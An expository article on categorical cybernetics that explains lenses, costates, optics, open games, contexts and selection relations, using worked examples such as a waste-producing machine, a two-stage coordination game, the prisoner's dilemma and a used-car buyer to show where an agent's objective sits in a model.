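# Where an agent's objective sits in categorical cybernetics: contexts, costates and losses

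## Two-way processes and their boundaries

Categorical cybernetics is a branch of applied mathematics that uses category theory, the general study of how processes compose, to model systems that act, receive feedback and adjust. Its examples come from game theory, machine learning, control engineering and statistics. Jules Hedges, a researcher in compositional game theory, which builds large games by joining small ones, proposed the field and its name in a 2019 blog post. In the CyberCat Institute's *What is Categorical Cybernetics?*, he repeats his definition of cybernetics as the control theory of complex systems, and of categorical cybernetics as the study of cybernetics using category theory. *A personal prospect of categorical cybernetics* (Capucci, 2023) also dates the proposal to 2019 and says Hedges had by then worked on compositional game theory for several years.

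By Hedges's account, cybernetics went through a hype cycle in the 1960s and 1970s, its advocates over-claimed, and the field collapsed. His revival has a narrower technical core, the bidirectional process, in which some information appears to flow backwards. The best-known example is backpropagation, which passes error signals from a neural network's output back towards its input during training. Hedges says several other procedures have the same form, including Bayesian inference, filtering, and value iteration (a way of computing how good each situation is in a sequential decision problem).

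All of these procedures seem to have a goal. Players want payoffs, and engineers train a network to lower its error. But a model in this style consists of functions joined at their ends, so it isn't obvious where the goal is. The answer depends largely on what the modeller attaches to the open ends of a process.

### Lenses

A category consists of objects and arrows between them. An arrow from A to B can be composed with an arrow from B to C to give an arrow from A to C. The result of composing several arrows must not depend on how they are grouped, and every object has an identity arrow that changes nothing. Sets and functions are the standard example. In categorical cybernetics, an arrow stands for a process, and the objects at its two ends describe its boundary, which is the kinds of thing that may pass in and out at each end.

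A function carries traffic one way. A lens carries it both ways, so each end of a lens needs two sets, one for what travels forward and one for what travels back. Hedges (2017), in *Morphisms of open games*, defines a lens from (X, S) to (Y, R) as a pair of functions

f : X → Y and f' : X × R → S.

The forward map f turns an input from X into an output in Y. The backward map f' takes the same input together with feedback from R, and produces feedback in S for whatever is upstream.

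In *The game semantics of game theory*, Hedges (2019) reads the definition as a conversation with four moves. An Environment picks x, a System replies with y, the Environment picks r, and the System replies with s. The two functions have their shape because of this order: y can depend only on x, while s comes last and can depend on both x and r.

Programmers first used lenses to edit data. *Coherence for lenses and open games* (2017) describes the forward map as a view that zooms in on part of a data structure, and the backward map as an update that carries a change in the part back to the whole. Lenses for editing usually have to obey laws, such as the requirement that reading a value just after writing it returns the value written. Hedges's definition imposes no such laws, and the lenses below do not generally obey them. Feedback in S can be money, a score or an error signal rather than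 a new version of the input.

Lenses compose. Let (f, f') run from (X, S) to (Y, R) and let (g, g') run from (Y, R) to (Z, Q). The composite sends x forward to g(f(x)). Backwards, it takes x and some feedback q from the far end, and returns

f'(x, g'(f(x), q)).

The feedback passes through g' first and f' second, the reverse of the forward order. The second lens's backward map, g', also needs the value f(x), so the forward pass has to happen first.

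### States and costates

Some ends of a process have nothing passing through them. The trivial boundary, the pair (1, 1), represents such an end. Here 1 is a set with one element, and a signal that can take only one value carries no information. Two kinds of lens have the trivial boundary at one end.

A state is a lens from (1, 1) to (X, S). Its forward map goes from 1 to X, so it picks out one element of X. Its backward map goes from 1 × S to 1. There is only one such function, because its target has one element, and it discards any feedback that arrives. A state is therefore determined by its chosen element of X, the value that starts the forward pass.

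A costate is a lens from (X, S) to (1, 1), and the same counting gives its content:

1. The forward map goes from X to 1. Only one such function exists, so it tells us nothing.
2. The backward map goes from X × 1 to S.
3. A pair in X × 1 is an element of X with a dummy value beside it, so a function from X × 1 to S is the same thing as a function from X to S.

A costate on (X, S) is thus a function k : X → S that takes an output and returns the feedback for it. Hedges also calls it a continuation, because it summarizes everything that happens after the process produces its output. Payoff functions and functions that score predictions are both examples.

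In the four-move conversation, costates belong to the Environment. At a boundary (X, S), the System plays an x and the Environment responds with an s, so a complete plan for the Environment is a function from X to S, which is a costate. This gives a first, somewhat awkward answer to the question about goals, which is that an objective supplied as a costate lies outside the process it applies to, among the facts about the world that the process will encounter.

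### Carrying an objective backwards

Suppose that a costate k closes the far end (Y, R) of a lens. Lens and costate together form a process from (X, S) to (1, 1), which is again a costate, now at the near end. The composition rule gives its formula:

x ↦ f'(x, k(f(x))).

Run x forward, apply k to the result, and send the feedback back through f' along with the original x.

Take f(x) = 2x, f'(x, r) = r − x and k(y) = 10 − y. It may help to imagine a machine that runs for x hours and produces 2x litres of waste. An inspector awards 10 points minus one for each litre, and the machine's running costs take off one more point for each hour. The costate at the near end is

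x ↦ (10 − 2x) − x = 10 − 3x.

At x = 3 the machine yields 6 litres and the inspector awards 4 points. Running the machine uses 3 of them, leaving 1. The inspector's rule, fixed at the far end, depends only on litres, but it becomes a derived objective at the near end that depends only on hours. An operator can use this derived objective to choose the hours without knowing that litres or inspectors exist.

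Longer chains behave in the same way. Suppose a treatment tank after the machine halves the waste and deducts one point, so that g(y) = y/2 and g'(y, q) = q − 1, and the inspector now measures what leaves the tank. Carrying the inspector's rule back through the tank gives 9 − y/2, and carrying that back through the machine gives 9 − 2x. Joining the machine and tank into one lens before attaching the inspector also gives 9 − 2x, as the grouping rule for composition requires. A modeller may therefore cut a long process at any point and treat everything beyond the cut as a single costate.

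This freedom makes the goal harder to locate by inspection. A derived objective need not rank things the way the original did. If someone at the far end awards one point per litre, so that k(y) = y, and running costs rise to three points an hour, the near end receives 2x − 3x = −x, so the payoff rises with output at the far end but falls with input at the near end. The near end also doesn't determine the far one, because a plain costate 10 − 3x with no machine would look exactly the same to the operator as the machine and inspector together.

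A costate is also only a function. The expression 10 − 3x assigns a number to each choice of hours x, but it does not specify whether high numbers are good. A short run is better if the number is a score, and a long run is better if it is a loss. Another part of the model has to specify which it is.

### Optics and residuals

A lens keeps the whole of x for its backward map, but an optic need not. An optic's forward map produces an output and a remembered value, the residual, and its backward map uses the residual in place of x. Riley (2018), in *Categories of Optics*, writes an optic from (X, S) to (Y, R) as a pair of maps X → M ⊗ Y and M ⊗ R → S, where ⊗ places two things side by side and M is the type of the residual. The machine above is an optic whose forward map sends x to (x, 2x) and whose backward map sends (m, r) to r − m. It could instead remember 3x and divide by three on the way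 back. Riley counts the two versions as the same optic, since they differ only in whether the residual is converted before or after the feedback arrives, which cannot be detected from outside. For sets, optics are exactly lenses. The extra generality matters in categories where one cannot freely copy x, as the definition of a lens requires. Riley proves that a costate on (X, S) is still a map from X to S, whereas his matching result for states needs an extra condition on the trivial object. An optic can be drawn as a diagram with one hole, and a theorem in *Monoidal su-categories* (2026) supports this choice of generalisation by identifying optics as the universal minimal theory of such diagrams.

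### The parameter port

None of the processes so far has settings. In the machine example, the only choice, the number of hours, comes from outside through the ordinary input. To represent a player with a strategy or a network with weights, *Towards Foundations of Categorical Cybernetics* (Capucci, Gavranović and colleagues, 2021) adds another boundary, the parameter port. A choice enters the process through this port, and feedback on that choice comes out through the same port.

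For sets, a process with a parameter port consists of three functions. The forward map takes a parameter p and an input x and returns an output. The two backward maps each take p, x and the feedback r. One returns feedback for whatever lies upstream, and the other returns feedback for the controller, meaning whoever or whatever supplied p. Capucci and colleagues use the term "arena" for the process considered apart from the agents who steer it.

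The machine now has a filter with a setting p between 0 and 6 that removes p litres of waste, so the output is 2x − p. The upstream feedback is still r − x. The controller receives r − p²/4, where p²/4 is a penalty for stronger filtering. With the same inspector, k(y) = 10 − y, and a run of x = 3 hours, the output is 6 − p and the inspector awards 4 + p. The upstream end receives 1 + p, and the controller receives 4 + p − p²/4.

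The same costate has produced two derived objectives with different optima. Someone upstream who cared only about the score arriving there would choose the strongest filter, p = 6. The controller's score peaks at 5 when p = 2 and falls to 1 at p = 6. When several such processes compose, the composite keeps all their parameter ports, each with its own feedback, so a large game or a deep network can contain as many derived objectives as it has controllers.

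Nothing in the arithmetic makes p a choice and x a mere input. If we relabelled the filter setting as a second input, every number above would stay the same. Capucci and colleagues say that agency is a property of the model of a system, not of the system, and they point out that a process with a parameter port is an ordinary process whose inputs the modeller has arranged differently.

A process with a parameter port now has three places where something can attach. In slides for a talk on the same work, Capucci, Gavranović and colleagues mark what goes where in four kinds of model:

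| Model | Input end | Output end | Parameter port |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised learning | training data | loss function | gradient descent |
| Game theory | prior | payoff function | choice of strategies |
| Variational inference | prior | data | optimisation of parameters |
| Reinforcement learning | environment | environment | policy optimisation |

Variational inference fits an approximate probability distribution to data. Reinforcement learning uses rewards to improve a policy, a rule for acting. In the rows for supervised learning and game theory, what one would naturally call the objective closes the output end. In variational inference, the output end holds data, and the errors that drive the optimisation emerge at the parameter port. The output end is therefore a good first place to look for an objective, but the objective is not always there. In every row, optimisation happens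 at the parameter port.

### Two ways to close the loop

Writers in this field speak of closing a system, or closing the loop, in two senses that are easy to run together.

One is capping, which means attaching something to every open wire so that no boundary remains. A state caps the input end and a costate caps the output end, and together they form the simplest kind of context. In *Compositional game theory* (2016), the state "says what happened in the past" and the utility function serves as a continuation for the future. Capping both ends of a lens that has no parameter port always gives the same result, because there is only one lens from (1, 1) to (1, 1). For example, if we feed 3 hours into the original machine and attach the inspector, the score of 1 arrives back at the input end, but the state discards it.

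Capping gives a more useful result when the machine has a parameter port. Capping the input and output of the filtered machine leaves the function p ↦ 4 + p − p²/4, which maps each setting to the controller's feedback. Capucci and colleagues then cap the port itself with a selection relation, a rule for which choices an agent accepts given such a function. If the agent accepts whatever maximises the feedback, the closed system has one solution, p = 2. The selection relation determines this solution without describing any process of trying and revising settings over time.

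Iterating, the other sense, means using the feedback from one round to produce the parameter for the next. Capucci and colleagues observe that processes with parameter ports contain no such mechanism by themselves, and that different fields fill the gap differently: machine learning models the updating explicitly, while game theory looks directly for the equilibrium. Suppose that the filter's controller receives the slope of the score, 1 − p/2, in place of the score, and adds it to the current setting after each round. Starting from 0, the settings run 0, 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on towards 2, the solution that capping gave at once. A controller who subtracted the slope would go from 0 to −1 to −2.5 and leave the filter's range at the first step. The machine and the inspector are identical in both cases, and only the update rule differs. (Gradient descent, the usual rule for neural networks, subtracts,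 because there the number is an error to reduce.)

A post from the CyberCat Institute gives iteration a general form. The far end keeps its costate k : X → S. The near end receives a starting value x₀ in X and an iterator, a function i : S → X that turns each piece of feedback into the next input. Together they generate the infinite stream x₀, i(k(x₀)), i(k(i(k(x₀)))), and so on.

This recipe doesn't require the stream to improve. Suppose the stream starts at 3, the iterator returns the feedback unchanged, and the feedback is the derived costate 10 − 3x from the original machine, treated now as bare arithmetic. The stream then runs 3, 1, 7, −11, 43, with ever wider swings. The costate served as an objective when an operator at the near end chose the hours, but here it is one step of a recurrence, and nothing in the loop compares two of its values and prefers one.

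## Contexts: the surroundings that give an open game its payoffs

A lens passes feedback backwards, and an open game adds a part that ranks one piece of feedback above another. An open game is a fragment of a game that gets its payoffs from its surroundings, and a modeller can describe it before deciding what those surroundings are.

### What an open game contains

An open game from (X, S) to (Y, R) has four components, which Hedges, Shprits and colleagues (2016), in *Compositionality and String Diagrams for Game Theory*, list as follows:

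- a set Σ of strategy profiles, each with one strategy for every player inside the game;
- a play function Σ × X → Y, which turns a profile and an observation into a move;
- a coplay function Σ × X × R → S, which produces the feedback for whatever lies upstream;
- an equilibrium function, which takes a context and returns the profiles that are in equilibrium there.

A context is a pair (h, k), where the history h is an element of X and the continuation k is a function from Y to R. These are the state and costate of the previous section, renamed for games.

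For each profile σ, the play and coplay functions are the forward and backward maps of a lens. An open game is therefore a family of lenses, one per profile, together with a rule for which profiles are in equilibrium in each context.

Coplay is the least familiar component. *Compositional game theory* illustrates it with an example in which you give a friend money to buy a bottle of champagne. He deals with a shop you never see, and your payoff is the bottle he hands back. His coplay function computes what he hands back.

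The context supplies the payoff function, k, which is not one of the open game's four components. The definition of an open game puts no conditions on the equilibrium function, so a game's equilibria need not depend on k. In practice they do, because modellers build games from a small stock of parts, and the part that represents a player has an equilibrium rule that depends on k.

### One decision, then two

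Bolt, Hedges and Zahn (2019), in *Bayesian open games*, describe players as "lenses that care about the feedback they receive from the environment". The simplest such player is a single decision. The player observes some x in X, chooses some y in Y, receives a real number, and passes nothing upstream. The choice may depend on the observation, so a strategy is a function σ : X → Y. In the context (h, k), σ is in equilibrium exactly when

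σ(h) ∈ argmax(k),

where argmax(k) is the set of moves at which k takes its largest value. (Argmax is one choice rule among several, and a later section treats the rule separately from the payoffs.) This test looks at σ only at h. What the player would have done after some other observation makes no difference.

Now let an open game G run from (X, S) to (Y, R) and let H follow it, from (Y, R) to (Z, Q). A profile for the composite is a pair (σ, τ), with σ for G and τ for H. In a context (h, k), where k now goes from Z to Q, the pair is in equilibrium when two conditions hold:

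1. σ is in equilibrium in G in the context (h, k'), where k' is k carried back through H while H's players follow τ.
2. τ is in equilibrium in H in the context (y, k), where y is the move that σ produces from h.

The formula for k' is the one that carried the inspector's rule back through the machine. With P and C for H's play and coplay functions, it reads

k'(y) = C(τ, y, k(P(τ, y))).

Bolt and colleagues call (h, k') and (y, k) local contexts. G's players face a continuation that already includes H's strategies, and H's players face a history that already includes G's. Each player therefore considers changing only their own strategy, with everyone else's held fixed. This is the test for a Nash equilibrium, a profile in which no player can gain from such a change.

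In one two-stage game, player 1 picks L or R, then player 2 sees the pick and answers l or r. The payoffs, with player 1's first, are (3, 1) for Ll, (1, 3) for Rr, and (0, 0) for Lr and Rl. Both players want to coordinate, but player 1 prefers Ll and player 2 prefers Rr. The payoffs depend on both moves, but plain composition would pass player 1's pick only to player 2. The model therefore copies the pick, sending one copy to player 2 and the other to the payoff function.

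A strategy for player 2 is a plan with a reply to each pick, and there are four such plans. Each one gives player 1 a different continuation:

| Player 2's plan | Reply to L | Reply to R | Player 1 gets for L | Player 1 gets for R | Player 1's best picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| match | l | r | 3 | 1 | L |
| always l | l | l | 3 | 0 | L |
| always r | r | r | 0 | 1 | R |
| mismatch | r | l | 0 | 0 | L or R |

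The payoff function is the same in every row, but player 1's derived objective varies with player 2's strategy. It peaks at L if player 2 matches and at R if player 2 always answers r.

In one profile, player 1 picks R and player 2 always answers r. Player 1's pick is a best response, since R earns 1 and L would earn 0. Player 2's local context has history R and a continuation that gives 0 for l and 3 for r, so r is also a best response and the profile is a Nash equilibrium. The other two equilibria are L with "match" and L with "always l". No profile with "mismatch" is an equilibrium, because player 2 would do better by switching to the reply that matches player 1's pick.

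### Nash or subgame perfect

The equilibrium at R depends on a reply that player 2 would not want to make. If player 1 picked L, player 2 would earn 0 by answering r and 1 by answering l. The plan "always r" survives because player 1 never picks L, and the test does not cover what happens after moves that nobody makes.

Game theorists often use a stricter standard, subgame perfect equilibrium. The strategies must remain an equilibrium from every point at which the game could restart, including points play never reaches. In the example, player 2 must answer L with l and R with r, so only L with "match" qualifies.

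The papers on open games do not all use the same notion. *Compositional game theory* uses the two conditions above in a slightly different form. Instead of an equilibrium function, it has a best response relation, which links each profile to the profiles made up of best replies to it. The equilibria are the profiles that are best replies to themselves. This definition tests player 2's plan only at the move player 1 actually makes, so it yields Nash equilibria. Bolt and colleagues use the same rule for their deterministic games, as does Hedges in his paper on game semantics, where he notes that it gives Nash and not subgame perfect equilibria.

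Hedges and colleagues changed the second condition to require that τ be in equilibrium after every move that any strategy for G could produce. "Always r" now fails at L, and the composite has subgame perfect equilibria.

Their ultimatum game example contains an error. In the game, player 1 proposes a split of a pie and player 2 accepts or rejects it. If she rejects it, both get nothing. The example lists as subgame perfect a profile in which player 2 rejects every proposal. This profile fails their condition because player 2 would gain by accepting any split that gave her a positive share. For a pie of 10 units, two profiles satisfy the condition. In one, player 1 claims all 10 and player 2 accepts every proposal. In the other, player 1 claims 9 and player 2 rejects only a claim of 10.

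Hedges's paper on morphisms of open games accommodates both Nash equilibrium and subgame perfection by defining maps from one open game to another. A map from the trivial open game to G amounts to a profile and a continuation such that the profile is in equilibrium after every history. The whole two-stage game has only the trivial history, so there the condition gives Nash equilibrium. Player 2's stage has two histories, L and R. If a modeller also imposes the condition on that stage, player 2 needs a good reply to each, which gives subgame perfection.

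The choice affects what objective we would infer from a player's surroundings. Under the Nash rule, player 1 can face a continuation built from a threat that player 2 would never carry out, whereas subgame perfection allows only continuations that player 2's payoffs support.

### The other players as surroundings

Hedges illustrates this arrangement with an example from the computer scientist Samson Abramsky. Tom, Tim and Tony are talking in a room. From Tom's point of view, Tom is the System, and Tim and Tony form the Environment. From Tim's point of view, Tim is the System, and the other two form the Environment. Local contexts make this idea exact, because each player's context includes the other players' strategies.

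Hedges and colleagues give an economic example in which a monopolist sets the price p of an input, and two rival firms that use it then choose how much to produce. Suppose that the firms' product sells for 12 minus their total output, and that each firm pays p per unit and has no other costs. In equilibrium each firm produces (12 − p)/3. The monopolist's continuation is therefore

p ↦ 2p(12 − p)/3,

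which peaks at 24 when p = 6. The two firms are maximising profits of their own, but to the monopolist they amount to a quadratic curve.

Players who move at the same time are also part of each other's contexts. In the prisoner's dilemma, if the other player cooperates, each player's continuation gives 2 for cooperating and 3 for defecting. If the other player defects, it gives 0 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. Both players therefore defect, although a single agent in charge of both moves would cooperate. A pair of maximisers need not behave as a maximiser, and *Compositional game theory* gives this as a reason not to require every open game to maximise something. With that requirement, composing two players could produce something that was not an open game.

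A closed game in the same paper retains only a set of profiles and a best response relation, so anyone who receives only the closed game cannot work out how many objectives went into it. For example, the prisoner's dilemma has four profiles, and mutual defection is the best response to all of them. If a single player chooses a number from 1 to 4 and receives that amount, the game also has four profiles, and choosing 4 is the best response to all of them. The paper treats games as equal when their profiles and best responses correspond, so it counts these two as the same closed game, even though the first has two players with conflicting interests and the second has only one player. The paper attributes this to the use of equivalence classes and says that a richer construction avoids it.

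### A contest over equilibrium

Hedges treats the System and the Environment as opponents, with the System trying to reach an equilibrium and the Environment trying to prevent one. The players inside the open game jointly control the System. A context (h, k) is a complete plan for the Environment in his four-move conversation from the previous section, and h is its opening move.

Few profiles win against every context. For a single decision with two or more possible moves, none do, because whatever move σ makes after h, the Environment can choose a k that gives a higher payoff to a different move. Hedges therefore focuses on which profiles win against a particular context.

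The moves played do not determine whether a strategy profile is an equilibrium. In the two-stage game, if player 1 picks R, player 2 answers r under both "match" and "always r", and the payoffs are 1 and 3 in both cases. The profile with "always r" is an equilibrium, but the one with "match" is not, because player 1 could have got 3 by picking L. Optimality depends on what would have followed from moves that nobody made, so any test for it must use whole strategies.

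Hedges concedes that talk of winning may be meaningless in ordinary game theory, which has only optimality and equilibrium. Talk of the Environment's aim needs the same caution, because the Environment receives no payoff for preventing an equilibrium and the mathematics places no equilibrium condition on its choices. Its hostility is part of the interpretation, since an environment that chose contexts at random would fit the same definitions.

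*Towards Functorial Language-Games* (Hedges and Lewis, 2018) defines a zero-player open game as one with exactly one strategy profile, which is in equilibrium in every context. Every lens gives such a game, including the waste-producing machine of the previous section. The machine's only profile is in equilibrium even if the inspector awards −100 points for every output, because a profile fails to be a Nash equilibrium only if some player would gain by deviating, and the machine contains no players. Being in equilibrium in every context is thus a sign that nothing in the game has a stake in the outcome.

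Payoff functions are also zero-player games, so the modeller can draw a game's boundary to include or exclude them. In the two-stage game, the modeller can leave the output end open and supply the payoffs as the continuation k. Alternatively, the modeller can attach the payoff function as another component and follow it with a counit, a zero-player game that takes a value travelling forward and sends it back as feedback. The game then has no open ends and only a trivial context. *Compositional game theory* shows that the best responses are the same either way. In both versions, the payoffs lie outside each player's decision.

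The counit has no counterpart that turns feedback into a value a player could observe. Such a counterpart would be a lens out of the trivial boundary, which has to emit its forward value before any feedback arrives. Players can therefore reason about a payoff but cannot observe it in advance.

### What counts as a context

The pair (h, k) suits deterministic lenses. For processes in general, a post by Hedges for the CyberCat Institute starts from how contexts change when part of a system joins the surroundings. We can picture a context as a diagram with a hole for a process from X to Y. If we put a process f from X to X' at the entrance of the hole and a process g from Y' to Y at the exit, the remaining hole fits a process from X' to Y'. For the pair (h, k), this sends h forward through f and k back through g, as sequential composition does.

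When two processes run side by side, their context has a hole that fits both. Filling one half with player 2's decision leaves a context with a hole for player 1's decision, and vice versa. This is how each prisoner got a continuation.

In both cases, the material that goes into the hole has a smaller hole of its own, with something before it, something after it, and possibly a wire that carries a remembered value past it. That makes the material an optic, with the wire as its residual. Hedges therefore defines a system of contexts as a lax monoidal functor from optics to sets. A functor is a map between categories that respects composition. This one assigns a set of contexts to each shape of hole, and to each optic a function that converts contexts for the larger hole into contexts for the smaller one. "Lax monoidal" means that separate contexts for two processes always combine into a context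 for the pair, though not every context for the pair arises this way. The payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma, for example, form a context for two players that can't be split into separate ones, because each player's payoff depends on both moves.

In the most common system, a context consists of a state h and a costate k coupled through a residual M. The state produces an input in X and a remembered value in M. The process turns the input into an output in Y and leaves the remembered value unchanged. The costate then receives both the output and the remembered value. In a deterministic game the coupling makes no difference, because the remembered value is a constant that we can build into k, so the pair (h, k) is enough. Other systems of contexts lack this form, including one for repeated interaction, which a later section covers.

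Hedges says he presented the general definition in a post instead of a paper because he had no really compelling examples from outside categorical cybernetics. In applied work, he has never used the rule for combining separate contexts.

### Why chance needs the coupling

Deterministic open games leave out much of game theory, including chance, randomised strategies and private information. Poker has chance in its rules. Matching pennies, where one player wants two coins to match and the other wants them to differ, has no equilibrium unless the players can randomise. A used-car dealer knows things about the car that the buyer does not. Bolt and colleagues extended open games to cover all three.

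Letting every map in a lens return a probability distribution breaks composition. The composition formula uses f(x) twice, once to send an output forward and once to give the next lens's backward map its input. If f tosses a coin, it tosses separately for each use, so player 2's feedback may concern a toss that player 2 never saw. Optics avoid this problem because the residual stores the result of a single toss.

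The context was harder to get right. The natural guess is a random state and a random costate, meaning a probability distribution on X and a function from Y to distributions on R. Bolt and colleagues call this a red herring. With such contexts, they show, open games no longer form a monoidal category, the kind of category in which side-by-side composition behaves properly. Their replacement has three parts:

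- a set Θ of states that the players cannot observe;
- a joint probability distribution on Θ × X;
- a function from Θ × Y to distributions on R.

Chance draws a hidden state and an observation together. The player sees only the observation, but the payoff may depend on both the hidden state and the move. The residual Θ couples the state to the costate.

Suppose half of all used cars are good. Four in five good cars look shiny, but only one in five bad cars does. Buying a good car is worth 3 to the buyer, buying a bad one is worth −2, and walking away is worth 0. After seeing a shiny car, the buyer expects 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 2 = 2 from a purchase. After seeing a dull one, she expects 0.2 × 3 − 0.8 × 2 = −1. She should buy only shiny cars, which earns her an average of 1 per car she sees.

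An uncoupled context can record that half the cars are shiny and that a purchase brings 3 or −2 with equal probability, but not that the shiny cars tend to be the good ones. Buying then appears to be worth 0.5 on average whatever the buyer sees, so she should buy every car and gains nothing by looking first.

Bolt and colleagues adapted this treatment of hidden information from the economist John Harsanyi. In the late 1960s, he replaced players who do not know which game they are in with players who receive partial information about a random draw and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. Bolt and colleagues show that their open games capture exactly the Bayesian games that result.

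Composition can make the coupling necessary even when no hidden state affects the payoffs of the whole game. Suppose two players see the same fair coin, each calls heads or tails, and both receive 1 if the calls agree. The payoffs depend only on the calls, so the context of the whole game needs no hidden state. But if player 2 calls whatever she sees, her observation is part of player 1's surroundings. Player 1 cannot see it directly, but it affects his payoff and always equals his own observation.

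Player 1 earns 1 every time if he also calls what he sees, and 0 if he calls the opposite. An uncoupled local context would average over player 2's observation and give 0.5 to either call, so it would accept all of his strategies. The costate alone therefore can't rank his calls. Heads is his best call when the coin shows heads and his worst when it shows tails, so his objective depends on the correlation between their observations.

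## Selection relations: what an agent does with its payoffs

A context gives a player a function from moves to payoffs, and the player's equilibrium rule picks out the acceptable moves. The original open games combine the rule and the decision in one component, so a modeller who adds a decision must also specify what the player wants. In *The algebra of predicting agents*, Bolt, Hedges and Winschel (2018) define an agent by fixing a choice rule E, which takes a continuation k and returns a set of acceptable moves. The single decision in the previous section is the case where E is argmax.

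Capucci and colleagues separated the two in their 2021 paper. They model a decision as only an arena. A strategy enters through the parameter port, the forward map applies it to the observation, and the backward map sends the resulting payoff out through the same port. The arena includes no preference for high payoffs over low ones. The payoff function is a costate that closes the output end, and a selection relation on the parameter port specifies what the agent does with the payoffs. *Translating Extensive Form Games to Open Games with Agency* (Capucci, Ghani and colleagues, 2021) uses the term "open game with agency" for an arena together with a selection relation.

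Such a pair always yields an open game in the older sense. Attaching a context (h, k) to the arena gives a function from strategy profiles to rewards, and the equilibria are the profiles that the selection relation accepts for that function. An open game does not in general determine such a pair, so the pair is more specific. Capucci and colleagues consider this an improvement, partly because it makes explicit the rewards that agents actually optimise.

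### Choosing from a function

For a set X of choices and a set R of outcomes, a selection relation is a relation

ε ⊆ X × (X → R).

The pair (x, k) belongs to ε when the agent regards x as a good choice given k, the function that assigns an outcome to every choice. The pair includes the whole function k, so the agent can compare x with the alternatives. The standard example, argmax, contains (x, k) exactly when k(x) ≥ k(x') for every x' in X. Argmin reverses the inequality.

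The selection relation indicates whether high numbers are good, which a costate does not. In the first section, the controller of the filtered machine faced the function 4 + p − p²/4 for settings between 0 and 6. Argmax accepts only p = 2, and argmin accepts only p = 6. If the modeller negates the function and replaces argmax with argmin, the solution is p = 2 again, so the direction depends on the function and the relation together.

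Selection functions are older than categorical cybernetics. Capucci (2021), in *Games with players*, draws on a 2010 paper by Martín Escardó and Paulo Oliva that connects them with backward induction, the method of solving a sequential game from its last move. A quantifier is a function of type (X → R) → R, which reduces a function k : X → R to a single outcome. Examples are max, which returns the largest payoff, and "there exists", which turns a true-or-false test on X into one truth value. A selection function has type (X → R) → X and returns a choice that achieves that outcome. Hedges (2015), in *The selection monad as a CPS translation*, notes that selection functions appear in game theory, proof theory and topology. The same type appears in a LessWrong post, *riffing on the agent type*, which credits Scott Garrabrant with proposing (A → O) → A as a first approximation to what an agent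 is, with A for actions and O for outcomes.

A function of this type has to return one choice even when several are equally good. Selection relations can accept any number of choices, including none. Capucci and colleagues say single-valued functions behave better mathematically but are less flexible for describing agents.

In the language of lenses, x is a state and k is a costate of (X, R). A selection relation is therefore a relation between states and costates. In his talk, Capucci suggests thinking of it as a predicate on contexts.

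### Pushing a selection relation along a lens

Suppose an agent has a selection relation ε on (X, S), and a lens with forward map f and backward map f' runs from (X, S) to (Y, R). The agent's choices now have consequences in Y, where someone else supplies a continuation k : Y → R. The pushforward of ε along the lens is a selection relation on (Y, R). It accepts y for k when there is some x with f(x) = y that ε accepts for the carried-back function

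x ↦ f'(x, k(f(x))).

The machine from the first section turns x hours into 2x litres and deducts one point per hour. Suppose a buyer awards k(y) = 3y − y²/4 points for y litres, and the operator maximises the points left after the deduction. The award peaks at 6 litres, but the operator maximises 6x − x² − x = 5x − x², which peaks at 2.5 hours, or 5 litres. The pushforward of argmax therefore accepts 5 litres, where argmax on litres would accept 6. Someone who saw only the litres and the awards would wrongly conclude that the operator was not a maximiser, because they would not see the hourly deduction.

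### One agent or two in the Prisoner's Dilemma

The Nash product combines the selection relations of agents who choose separately. Let ε be a relation on (X, R) and δ a relation on (Y, Q), and let k assign a pair of outcomes to each pair of choices. The Nash product ε ⊠ δ accepts (x, y) for k when two conditions hold:

1. ε accepts x for the first agent's outcomes, with y held fixed.
2. δ accepts y for the second agent's outcomes, with x held fixed.

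If both relations are argmax, these are the conditions for a Nash equilibrium in pure strategies (strategies without randomisation). Capucci, Ghani and colleagues prove the corresponding result for any finite number of players. The definition also applies when the agents have different selection relations, for example when one maximises and the other follows a different rule.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player chooses C (cooperate) or D (defect). The arena passes both moves forward to the payoff function and returns each player's payoff at that player's port.

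| Moves | Payoffs | Player 1's gain from switching | Player 2's gain from switching | Sum of payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC | (2, 2) | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| CD | (0, 3) | 1 | −1 | 3 |
| DC | (3, 0) | −1 | 1 | 3 |
| DD | (1, 1) | −1 | −1 | 2 |

With a separate argmax agent at each port, the Nash product accepts only DD, the one row in which neither player gains by switching.

Capucci and colleagues then give both moves to a single agent who maximises the sum of the payoffs. They use a lens that leaves the moves unchanged in the forward direction and adds the two payoffs in the backward direction. The agent receives one number for each pair of moves and accepts only CC. A profile that maximises this sum is Hicks optimal. This is a stronger condition than Pareto optimality, which requires only that nobody could do better without somebody else doing worse.

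The moves and the payoff function are the same in both versions, so the solution also depends on the modeller's choice of who optimises what. In a third version, two agents still choose separately, but the backward map gives player 1 his own payoff and player 2 the sum. Player 1 defects whatever player 2 does. Player 2 cooperates, because her cooperation raises the sum from 2 to 3 if he defects and from 3 to 4 if he cooperates. The only solution is DC. Exchanging the two players' aims gives CD, so each of the four outcomes is the unique solution under some assignment.

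Having a single agent choose both moves doesn't guarantee mutual cooperation either. If the payoff for defecting against a cooperator were 5 instead of 3, two separate maximisers would still defect. The single agent would accept CD and DC, whose payoffs sum to 5, and reject CC.

The modeller can describe the agent who maximises the sum either by attaching the adding lens to the arena and using plain argmax, or by leaving the arena unchanged and pushing argmax forward along the lens. Capucci and colleagues call these descriptions equivalent but not the same. The first makes the addition part of the situation, while the second makes it part of the agent's preferences. The solution is CC either way, so the outcome gives no reason to prefer one description.

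### An agent with several decisions

Splitting a decision between two agents can change which outcomes are selected, even when both agents receive the same payoff. Suppose every agent receives 1 if both moves are L, 2 if both are R, and 0 otherwise. With two argmax agents, each choosing one move, LL is a Nash equilibrium, because either agent would fall from 1 to 0 by switching alone. A single argmax agent who controls both moves can switch both at once, so it selects only RR.

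Capucci, Ghani and colleagues make the same comparison with game trees. In a three-player game where players 1 and 3 always receive the same reward, a certain strategy profile is an equilibrium, but it stops being one when player 1 takes over player 3's move. Earlier open games worked badly for such cases because they tied each decision to its own agent. In his talk, Capucci says the earlier games checked for deviations at one decision at a time, whereas the new version computes the correct Nash equilibria.

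An agent's decisions may be far apart in the arena. Capucci, Ghani and colleagues link them by reparametrisation. They attach a lens to the parameter port so that the agent supplies a different kind of choice or receives different feedback. The adding lens above is one example. Another copies one move to two places, for a player who cannot tell which of two positions she is in and so must act the same way in both. Using such lenses, they translate game trees, including trees with hidden information, into open games with agency, and prove that the equilibria of these games are exactly the Nash equilibria of the original trees.

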